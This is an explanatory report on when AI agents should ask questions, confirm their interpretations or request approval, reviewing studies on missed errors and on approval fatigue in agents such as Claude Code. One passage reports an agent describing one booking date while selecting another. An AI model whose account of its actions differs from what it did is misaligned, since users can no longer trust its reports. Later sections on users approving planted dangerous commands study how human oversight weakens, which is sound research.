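Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting an agent ask only when it estimated that the information gain was high enough, which didn't reduce the demand at all. In a follow-up with three models and a hard limit, agents using this method chose less useful questions than they chose unaided. Zhang and colleagues had adapted the method from someone else's, so the result doesn't rule out better versions.

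A review step worked better. Before the agent asks an optional question, the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already available. The review reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 percent, but it also lowered the task score by 0.8 points. It removed 20 percent of the least useful questions and only 5 percent of the most useful.

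The assistant needs the record to avoid repeating questions. In the telecoms tasks, when GPT-6 Astra reviewed its questions without the record, 36 percent of those about the customer's phone line were repeats, compared with 1 percent when it had the record. People tend to forgive a new question, but being asked for the same phone number twice suggests that their first answer was ignored.

In the shopping tasks, the review also wrongly blocked questions about the user's preferences because the product page listed the options. A page that offers trousers in six waist sizes doesn't show which size the shopper wears. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the agent had to cite an earlier answer, name a tool that had returned the answer itself, or explain why no answer would change what it did. With three models, this raised the shopping score from 40.0 to 45.2, but it seemed to make the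 retail customer-service agents worse in development tests.

### When fewer questions are worse

These results don't support a general rule that fewer questions are better. In the shopping tasks, the opening request left out an average of 7.1 of the user's requirements, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31 percent of them. They asked too few questions or asked about the wrong things.

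The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor guide to how much it learns. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points more than when it couldn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. When each unit of user attention was valued at three points of task score, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. So a strict limit makes sense mainly for an agent that asks badly, and improving that agent's questions would help the user more.

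The right limit on questions also depends on the task. Limiting the assistant to one question kept 93 percent of the benefit in online shopping, where it can ask about size, colour and price in a single message, but only 20 to 35 percent in the three customer-service domains.

Zhang and colleagues score how well the agent completed the task, without giving extra weight to irreversible errors. If a limit on questions stopped the agent from asking which account to close, it would go ahead with its best guess. A limit is therefore safe only if it exempts questions about every high-stakes action, including those that no company policy mentions.

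### How quickly an answer loses its value

An assistant that limits its questions still has to decide when to ask them. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed a necessary detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it later in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the timing didn't depend on whether they noticed the missing detail.

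Each missing detail was the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent as many actions as it normally needed with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues expected answers to lose value as agents committed to an approach. If 40 percent of the actions so far depended on the missing detail, a late answer could be worth at most 60 percent of its initial value, and possibly less because repairing the work also takes effort.

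The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software.

| Missing detail | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
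| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learns the goal 10 percent of the way through a task recovers almost all of the lost success. At 30 percent it recovers only a quarter, and at 70 percent none. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10 percent means after the first or second action. An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should ask almost immediately.

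Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait until about halfway through a task, because an agent can often find the right data by exploring. The software repairs support this, since an answer at the halfway point still restored about 80 percent of the lost success. The MCP-Atlas results hardly support it, because an answer 30 percent of the way through restored only an eighth of the lost success. How long a question about inputs can wait seems to depend heavily on the kind of work.

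They also state that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their figures for software repair contradict this, because agents that received the goal, input or constraint even 90 percent of the way through the task did better than agents that never received it. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal made almost no difference, and the fall from 33 to 25 percent for inputs amounts to about two successes among 28 combinations of task and model. A late answer is usually worth less than an early one, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

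Learning a requirement partway through a task can make the result worse in some cases. In one example, an agent writing a budget report learns halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that went back to rescale the numbers sometimes introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting, and scored worse than if they had never heard about the rule.

The results for the other combinations are less useful. Too few tasks had missing context to judge those results. A third set, which simulates office work, was so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, but it did show that later answers led to more wasted work. None of the agents' earlier actions were unnecessary when the answer came at 10 percent, but about 22 percent were when it came at 90 percent. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because some of the extra actions may have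 given the agent useful information.

They also let three models from 2025 ask questions on the office tasks, in 100 sessions each. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the model to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the models did ask, it was generally too late for a question about the goal.

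### The same question an hour later

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on her department's spending by quarter. The agent estimates an 80 percent chance that she means calendar quarters and a 20 percent chance that she means the company's financial quarters. The report takes an hour, and a wrong guess would mean redoing 45 minutes of that work. The table uses invented numbers to compare asking at the start with asking when the report is almost finished.

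| | At the start | After an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | 10 seconds | 1 minute, because she has to recall the request |
| Getting back into her own work | None | 4 minutes |
| Waiting for her to see the question | None | 25 minutes |
| Redoing work, on average | None | 9 minutes (0.2 × 45) |

The wording and the agent's uncertainty are the same in both cases, but the late question takes 5 minutes of her attention instead of 10 seconds and delays the report by an average of 35 minutes.

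After an hour, asking may no longer be best. The agent could finish the report, write "calendar quarters" at the top and deliver it. If the user always notices a wrong choice, the average delay is only the 9 minutes of rework. If she might miss it and forward the report to the finance director, the agent should still ask, despite the inconvenience. After asking, it can reduce the delay by working on the parts of the report that don't depend on the answer.

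If the agent asks early, though, it may not yet know what it needs to ask. It might learn from the accounts that the department only reports by financial quarter, which would make the question unnecessary. Looking at the accounts changes nothing and takes little time. The best time to ask is often after the agent has looked at the material and before it starts work that relies on a guess.

### Updates that need no answer

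Messages from an agent take attention even when they only inform the user. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people in a mock-up of a car to test whether silence is less of a burden. Participants read requests aloud to a voice assistant, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

In one task, the assistant had to find Mr. Bergheim's address in an email, navigate there by the fastest route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. The silent version showed that it was planning, then said nothing for 33 seconds before giving the full result. The other version gave a spoken and on-screen update roughly every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts". Both finished after 45 seconds. A simpler task took 26 seconds.

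Participants rated the version with updates as faster, although it took exactly as long. They also trusted it more and had a better experience. Task load fell, although Kirmayr and colleagues had predicted that the updates would increase it. They measured task load by asking about mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

Kirmayr and colleagues report each effect as the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. The effect was 1.01 for perceived speed, 0.54 for the overall experience, 0.38 for trust and −0.26 for task load. If the differences follow a bell curve, the task load figure means that about 60 percent of people would find the updates less demanding than silence, and 40 percent more demanding.

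"I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" is an implicit confirmation, since it tells the driver which Bergheim the assistant has chosen. In Skantze's formula, a confirmation like this always adds its own length to the cost. But if the user would otherwise be wondering whether the assistant was still working, the update may be no burden, or may even make the wait easier. An agent that takes a while can therefore say how it interprets each step more freely than one that responds immediately.

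The participants all came from one car company, and the assistant followed a script in which it never made a mistake. The study therefore doesn't show whether drivers would have noticed the wrong Bergheim, or whether they were right to trust the assistant more. It also covered only waits of less than a minute, and updates every five seconds would almost certainly annoy drivers during an hour-long wait.

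In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted detailed updates again when a request was new, ambiguous or high-stakes. These preferences resemble Brennan and Hulteen's proposal for echoing commands, but add an exception for high stakes.

### Asking first or drafting first

An agent can also guess instead of asking, then show the user a draft to correct. Suppose she wants an invitation to a team dinner and hasn't mentioned the tone, the dress code, the reply date or whether partners are welcome. Answering questions about all four would take her 40 seconds. If the agent guesses each correctly 80 percent of the time, the draft will contain 0.8 errors on average. At ten seconds per correction, she will spend an average of 8 seconds fixing them.

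This assumes that she notices every error. If she misses one in five, she spends 6.4 seconds on corrections, and an average of 0.16 errors remain in the invitation. The draft is then better only if a missed error does less harm than losing about three and a half minutes of her time (33.6 seconds divided by 0.16). Getting the tone slightly wrong probably does less harm. Telling 40 people that they can bring their partners when the restaurant has only 40 seats does much more, so the agent should ask whether partners are invited and guess the rest.

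Drafts also help when people can't describe their preferences in advance. A user may not know how formal she wants an invitation to be until she reads "You are cordially invited" and dislikes it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents as everyday assistants, suggests that users correct drafts. Of the 121 participants who could change the agent's plans, 104 edited at least one. Participants who could comment on individual actions did so 91 times before the agent carried them out and 163 times afterwards, perhaps because mistakes are easier to see in a result than in a proposal. But participants involved in both the planning and the execution reported a higher cognitive load, and the number of edits doesn't show whether people changed the right things.

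For a long piece of work, a full draft has the same problem as a late question. If the user sees the spending report only when it is finished, a wrong guess about the quarters still means 45 minutes of rework. The agent could instead show her the table for one quarter after two minutes, with the dates in the heading. She can then correct the quarters, and anything else she dislikes in the table, before the agent builds the other three.

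## Whether users notice a misunderstanding when they are shown one

A heading with the dates of a quarter lets the user correct a wrong guess only if she reads it, compares the dates with the quarter she had in mind, notices that they differ, and tells the assistant in a way it understands. An error gets through if any of these four steps fails, so the missed-error rate in Skantze's formula covers four different problems.

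The chances of success at each step multiply. If each of the four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time once the user reaches it, she corrects 66 percent of the errors and lets 34 percent pass. HIGGINS's users let 82 percent pass, about what we would expect if each step succeeded 65 percent of the time.

Suppose the assistant writes "Cancelling the restaurant booking for Friday at 7 p.m." to a user who meant the meeting room, then waits a minute before acting. The table shows how each step could fail.

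| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Reading | She sees "Cancelling" and goes back to her work |
| Comparing | She reads the sentence but checks only that it mentions Friday |
| Recognising | She feels that something is off but doesn't work out what |
| Correcting | She types "No, the other one", and the assistant cancels the tennis court |

Users who read a confirmation but miss the misunderstanding need a different remedy from users who have stopped reading confirmations. Wording such as "the restaurant table, not the meeting room" makes it easier to compare the assistant's interpretation with what the user meant, but only if the user reads it.

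### Errors that pass without comment

People may not read an agent's statements until something has gone wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an exploratory study in which an agent did tasks such as planning a trip and kept a list of its actions, with screenshots. When the agent finished, participants typically looked at the final screenshot. They went through the list only if the result was not what they expected. An interpretation stated halfway down such a list is unlikely to prevent an error, though it can help the user find the cause afterwards.

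Zou's master's thesis, *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents* (2020), directly tested whether people react to a wrong statement. Each of 22 people had two short telephone conversations with a system that repeated details back to them. In one conversation, the system put the detail first, as in "OK, Wednesday. What time is the meeting?" In the other, it put the detail inside the next question, as in "What time do you want to reserve a meeting on Wednesday?" Zou calls only the second version implicit, but the system did not wait for agreement in either, so both count as implicit confirmations here.

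Near the end of each conversation, the system deliberately got a detail wrong, either inside a question or on its own after "OK". Six people reacted to neither error, and another five reacted only to the one after "OK". Half of the participants therefore let the error pass when it was inside a question, compared with about a quarter when it was on its own.

With these rates in Skantze's formulas for "ATM", implicit confirmation is the most efficient response at a missed-error rate of 50 percent only when the probability of being right is between about 0.95 and 0.98. At 27 percent, the range starts at about 0.92. This calculation mixes two very different systems, so it only illustrates how much the wording could matter.

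Zou's participants had little reason to object, because they lost nothing if the system got a detail wrong, the conversation was nearly over, and the system couldn't act on a correction. Some who stayed silent may have noticed the error and not bothered to mention it. The difference between the two wordings is also uncertain because there were so few participants, mostly students and recent graduates whom Zou found through social networks.

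### How people object when they do notice

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) examined what people say after a system states something wrong. Twenty people each telephoned two Dutch train timetable systems and made three enquiries with each, for a total of 120 dialogues. One system mainly used implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. Errors arose because the system misheard the caller or made a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

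The dialogues contained 487 confirmations with the callers' reactions. Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 from the main analysis, including all those in which the caller accepted an error, whether by accident or on purpose. The remaining 443 therefore show how people object to errors but not how often they miss them.

The exclusions allow a rough upper limit on how often callers accepted errors. The 443 exchanges include 145 faulty confirmations. If all 44 excluded exchanges were accepted errors, callers would have accepted 44 out of 189, or 23 percent. Only 29 of the 145 were implicit, so for implicit confirmations alone the share could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Even 60 percent would be well below the rate for HIGGINS. The train systems confirmed in whole sentences, which fits Skantze's suspicion that people didn't recognise his fragments as checks.

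| Caller's reaction | Explicit, correct | Explicit, faulty | Implicit, correct | Implicit, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Says nothing | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Says "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Says "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |

Objecting takes more words than agreeing, and objecting to an implicit confirmation takes the most, because the caller has to reject the system's assumption and also answer its question. Krahmer and colleagues describe a caller who asked to travel on the first day of Christmas. The system asked what time the caller wanted to travel on July 12. When the caller said nothing, the system apologised for not understanding and asked about July 12 again.

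There were only nine silent turns in all, and the 10.3 percent in the table is three turns out of 29, so the difference between implicit and explicit confirmation could easily be chance. But the example shows why silence is a poor sign of agreement. Nuance also warns that users may be unsure how to correct an implicit confirmation, and a user who is unsure may say nothing even after noticing the error.

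When the system explicitly asked callers to confirm wrong information, only 56.6 percent of their objections contained a word such as "no". Many callers just gave the right station or time, and a few said "yes" to the part that was right before correcting the rest, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". Treating every reply without a "yes" as an objection would have caught 94 percent of the errors, and 12 percent of the alarms would have been false.

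A current language model should easily understand "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". The rule still applies to software that handles replies more simply, such as with a button or a search for the word "yes". The rule also supports treating an unclear reply to an explicit confirmation as a "no" when the action is hard to undo.

### When the assistant misunderstands the correction

A user can notice an error, object to it and still not get it fixed. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analyzed 152 telephone dialogues between 39 students and TOOT, a train information system. Of the students' 2,328 turns, 672 were attempts to correct an earlier failure.

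TOOT got an average of 43 percent of the information wrong in people's first attempt at a correction, 57 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. People had begun to speak louder, at greater length and with more variation in pitch, and speech recognisers of the time were less accurate on such speech. This doesn't fully explain the errors, because TOOT also misrecognised about half of the corrections that sounded normal.

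Litman and colleagues compared three versions of TOOT. With explicit confirmation, users made an average of 1.3 corrections per task, and the system misrecognised 0.3 of them. With implicit confirmation, it misrecognised 3.2 of 4.6 corrections per task, and without confirmation, 4.8 of 7.1. About a quarter of corrections failed with explicit confirmation, compared with around 70 percent in the other two versions.

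The students also preferred explicit confirmation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their willingness to use such a system again at 3.5 with explicit confirmation, 2.6 with implicit and 1.7 with none. Explicit confirmation took more turns per task than implicit (13.4 versus 11.7), but the extra turns evidently bothered them less than repeated failures.

The type of confirmation probably explains only part of this. The explicit version also controlled the conversation more tightly, asking for one detail at a time and listening only for suitable answers, while the other two let the students say more at once. Replies are easier for any system to recognise when it is listening only for a city or a "yes".

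Typed corrections avoid the problem of loud or slow speech, but they can still be ambiguous. TOOT understood repetitions better than paraphrases, but repeating an ambiguous request doesn't clarify it. If an assistant says "Cancelling the restaurant table" and the user replies "No, Friday's booking!", the reply clearly rejects the restaurant but doesn't name the right booking. The assistant can work out the answer if the only other booking in the calendar is a meeting room, but it has to ask if there are more.

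### What people check after a clarifying question

The telephone studies are old, and their callers heard one detail at a time. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check a longer written answer from an AI assistant, and whether they check it differently after the assistant has asked them questions.

The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a night in New York or finding an apartment. Each scenario came with three fixed requirements, which stayed on the screen. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about preferences the scenario had left open, while for the rest it answered straight away. Every answer was about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each requirement.

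One of the three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it herself, and then recommend that she do so with a bracket that took two weeks to arrive. That answer matched the preference she had just expressed but missed the deadline.

Participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant, or said they would use the answer as it was.

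| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Described the error in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
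| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | No |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, and people asked for changes as a matter of taste to 11 percent of answers instead of 19 percent. But they also spent about a third less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of the faulty ones.

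Participants who had answered questions had an acceptance rate 15 points higher for correct answers and 13 points higher for faulty ones. They were therefore about as good as the others at telling the two apart, but more likely to accept either.

Part of the rise for faulty answers may also be harmless. People who disliked the suggested hotel would ask for a change whether or not they had noticed the error, and fewer people disliked the suggestions after the assistant had asked about their preferences. The share of people who described the error is a better measure of detection, and it fell by only 8 percentage points, which could be chance. Zheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out an effect, since a larger study might have confirmed a difference of that size.

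The evidence is firmer that people missed errors more often in or near the parts the assistant had asked about. Among participants who answered questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty answer unchanged when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere. They described the error in 23 percent of cases when it was next to a question's subject and in 37 percent when it was not. Both differences are statistically significant.

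When the error was in a part of the answer that the assistant's questions had not covered, these participants did about as well as people who had been asked no questions, 38 percent of whom described the error. The extra misses were concentrated in the parts that the questions had covered, although these participants reviewed the whole answer faster.

The same thing could happen with the Friday bookings. The assistant asks "The room or the restaurant?", the user says "The room", and the assistant replies "Cancelling the meeting room for next Friday at 10 a.m." She sees the room she has just chosen and may not notice that the date is a week late.

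### Noticing an error and leaving it in

At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. The replies help show which of the four steps failed. Participants said they had noticed the specific error in 162 of the 360 faulty answers (45 percent), had only suspected that something was wrong in 84, and had noticed nothing in 114.

When people suspected a problem, they still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when they noticed no problem. A vague doubt apparently didn't lead them to look again, although the list of requirements was beside the answer.

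In 24 percent of the cases where people said they had noticed the error, they still did not mark the paragraph for a change. Some may have decided that the requirement didn't matter, since the apartment and the lock were imaginary. Others may have missed the error, then claimed to have noticed it once it was explained. Zheng and colleagues' measures can't distinguish these possibilities, but most errors clearly went unnoticed, so nobody could have corrected them.

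Whether users notice an error also depends on what they have to compare. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed that an answer conflicted with a stated requirement, but only one noticed a factual error, which required comparing the answer with its source. This is a reason to show users statements they can check from what they already know. For example, a user can check "the five people on your project" from memory, but she would have to look up "the people on distribution list 14".

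People also report their own habits inaccurately. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when using AI in daily life, but as a group the participants described the error in only 34 percent of faulty answers. A designer who asks users whether they read confirmations should expect a higher figure than a test with planted errors would give.

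### Why feeling understood might reduce checking

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations, the first from grounding theory. When an assistant asks a question and uses the answer, it gives the user evidence that it has understood her, and she may treat that part of the task as settled. The evidence is real but covers only the preference she stated. The assistant has shown that it knows she wants to fit the lock herself, and she takes this as a sign that the delivery date is right too.

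The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Those who had answered questions felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of and less need to double-check on this task, but they did not trust the assistant significantly more in general.

The other explanation is that the paragraphs were more appealing. A paragraph about a lock she can fit herself, which is what she asked for, looks like a considered reply, so she skims it. This would produce the same pattern of missed errors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An assistant that remembered her preference from an earlier conversation could write the same paragraph without asking. If people checked that paragraph just as little, the cause would be the appeal of the content, not the exchange.

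People had already thought about two of the three topics before the answer arrived, so familiarity could explain some of the time saved. It doesn't explain as easily why they accepted more errors in those topics.

Clarifying questions can still be worth asking, because they can prevent errors. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this benefit, since they kept the number of faulty answers the same in both groups to compare how people checked them. In their study, people accepted 39 out of 100 faulty answers without questions and 52 out of 100 with them. At those rates, fewer faulty answers get through overall if the questions reduce their number by more than a quarter (0.75 × 52 = 39). Asking "The room or the restaurant?" should easily achieve that when the assistant can't tell which one the user means, but a question asked mainly to seem attentive might not.

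Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work more carefully in the areas it has asked about, because the user is likely to check those less. It could also show which requirements it has verified and which parts rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could strengthen the impression that it needs no attention. They also propose asking the user to compare the plan with a particular requirement, such as the installation deadline, but they tested none of these ideas.

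### From clarifying questions to confirmations

The experiment tested clarifying questions, so its results may not apply to confirmations. None of the questions were about the errors that Zheng and colleagues planted. Someone who has to answer "Cancel the restaurant table?" is being asked about the mistake itself, and might catch it more often than the participants caught a late delivery date.

Feeling understood could still make users less careful afterwards. A user who has correctly confirmed the booking may look less closely at the email that follows, just as participants looked less closely at the paragraphs they had helped to shape. If so, a confirmation would help the user catch errors in the detail it mentions but make them less attentive to the details around it. This is another reason to show the recipients in the confirmation itself.

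The participants were also checking requirements that the researchers had given them, and people may remember their own deadline better than one they read a minute ago. But Zheng and colleagues told participants to evaluate each answer against the requirements, kept the requirements on display, and made participants wait at least 20 seconds before continuing. A user at work has none of these prompts. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often users of a real assistant miss errors, and it isn't clear whether its figures are too high or too low.

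### Whether people check more when more is at stake

Participants in these studies did not have to live in the apartment, pay for the car or take the train journeys. If people read more carefully when they have something to lose, the error rates from these studies would make confirmation look less effective for serious actions than it is.

Some indirect evidence suggests that users notice a misunderstanding when they are shown one. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. A language model sorted them into four levels of stakes according to how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. Users took the output without changes in 21 percent of conversations at the lowest level and 13 percent at the highest. High-stakes conversations were also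 nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns instead of 6.5, and users mainly asked for explanations or further detail in 21 percent of them.

These users were reworking what Claude had written, which is different from checking how it had interpreted their request. A contract may need more changes than a birthday message simply because it is more complicated. People with different skills also bring different tasks, and the figures don't show whether the extra effort uncovered any errors. The conversations also didn't come from Anthropic's agent products, where a missed misunderstanding can lead directly to an action.

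Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when checking is more worthwhile. That study concerned AI advice, but the same reasoning could apply when an assistant states how it interpreted a request. Users would have more reason to check the interpretation only if they knew what they stood to lose. For example, someone who thinks a deleted account can be restored has little reason to double-check which account is named.

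No experiment appears to have shown people an assistant's interpretation of their own request, varied the stakes and counted how many errors they missed. In a fairly simple version, participants could order a real gift worth $2 or $50, with the assistant stating the wrong item or address in a random fifth of cases. Half of each group could see the statement in passing, and the other half would have to answer yes or no. This would give a missed-error rate and a false approval rate at each level of stakes. Until someone runs it, a designer who uses the same rates for a timer and a bank transfer is assuming that the stakes don't affect them.

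### When the statement is right and the action is wrong

All four steps can also work without protecting the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, the agent's most frequent error was a mismatch between the action it described and the one it carried out. In the travel planning task, the list of actions included a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

A user who compared the list with her plans would have found nothing to correct, because the agent had understood the date and then selected a different one. If asked "Start on July 4?", she would have correctly said "yes", and the error would have remained. To catch it, the assistant has to read the date from the booking page after selecting it and show it to the user before she pays.

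## Frequent approval requests and how to keep them effective

Showing the user the date from the booking page before she pays works only if she reads it. If the assistant has already asked her to approve 30 actions today and all were fine, she may approve this one without reading the date. Psychologists call this habituation, which means that people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence.

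It is sensible to approve some requests without reading them. As an invented example, suppose one approval request in 200 is wrong, reading a request properly takes eight seconds, and clicking takes one. Reading all 200 takes the user an extra 23 minutes and catches one error. If that error would take five minutes to fix, she is better off just clicking. But she will still be in the habit of clicking without reading when the assistant asks whether to delete her account.

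### What security warnings showed

People also habituate to warnings without deciding to stop reading them. A 2015 study used fMRI to measure people's brain activity as they repeatedly saw computer security warnings. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), reports a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure, and further drops after that. Warnings that changed their appearance each time held people's attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate mouse-tracking experiment.

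Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, used fMRI and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell quickly within each session and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. They then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings people see when they install apps. People heeded the warnings much less by the end, but those whose warnings changed appearance kept heeding them at a high rate. Four versions of the warning were enough to sustain attention in the laboratory, according to Boing Boing's summary, *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

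Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, on how ordinary notifications make people less responsive to security warnings that resemble them. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different kind of response, reduced the effect. An assistant that uses the same box and "Allow" button for reading a calendar and for deleting an account therefore teaches users to ignore the deletion request.

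Security warnings often require users to judge something they can't, such as whether a website is genuine. A user confirming a booking knows which one she meant, so she has a better chance of spotting an error if she reads the confirmation. The experiments suggest that getting her to read it is the harder part.

### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97 percent.

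These rates don't show that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is routine, such as running a test, and should be approved. An approval rate depends on both how many requests are bad and how many of the bad ones users notice. Each of these invented groups of users approves 97 percent of 1,000 requests.

| Group | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | False approval rate |
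|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Skims | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Hardly looks | 10 | 1 | 29 | 90% |

To tell the groups apart, someone has to know which requests were bad without relying on the users' answers, and the easiest way is to plant some bad requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86 percent approved it. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

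The decline is consistent with habituation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not protecting their own files, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But even if real users caught three times as many errors as the testers, they would still approve 59 percent of errors. In the calculation for "ATM", explicit confirmation was not worthwhile at any level of confidence once users approved more than about 36 percent of errors.

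The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual approval requests. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the gap isn't a direct measure of how carefully they read. It does suggest that they are willing to object when they're shown something readable.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

Users can also switch off approval requests and watch the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

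| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for its stops, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). Another 13 percent of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11 percent were to ask for approval or confirmation.

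Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions are evidence that experienced users are still watching.

The rival interpretation is that many users have simply stopped checking. Interruptions could rise anyway, because a user who turns off approval requests has no other way to object while the agent works. Suppose a new user sees three requests per turn, refuses 3 percent of them and also interrupts in 5 percent of turns. She objects in about 13 percent of turns. If she then approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9 percent of turns, her interruptions have nearly doubled but she objects less often than before. (The three requests per turn are invented.)

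The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users already had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. The averages don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt.

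Other studies give the rival interpretation some support. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. That figure doesn't show how risky automatic approval is, because the reports don't cover sessions in which nothing went wrong.

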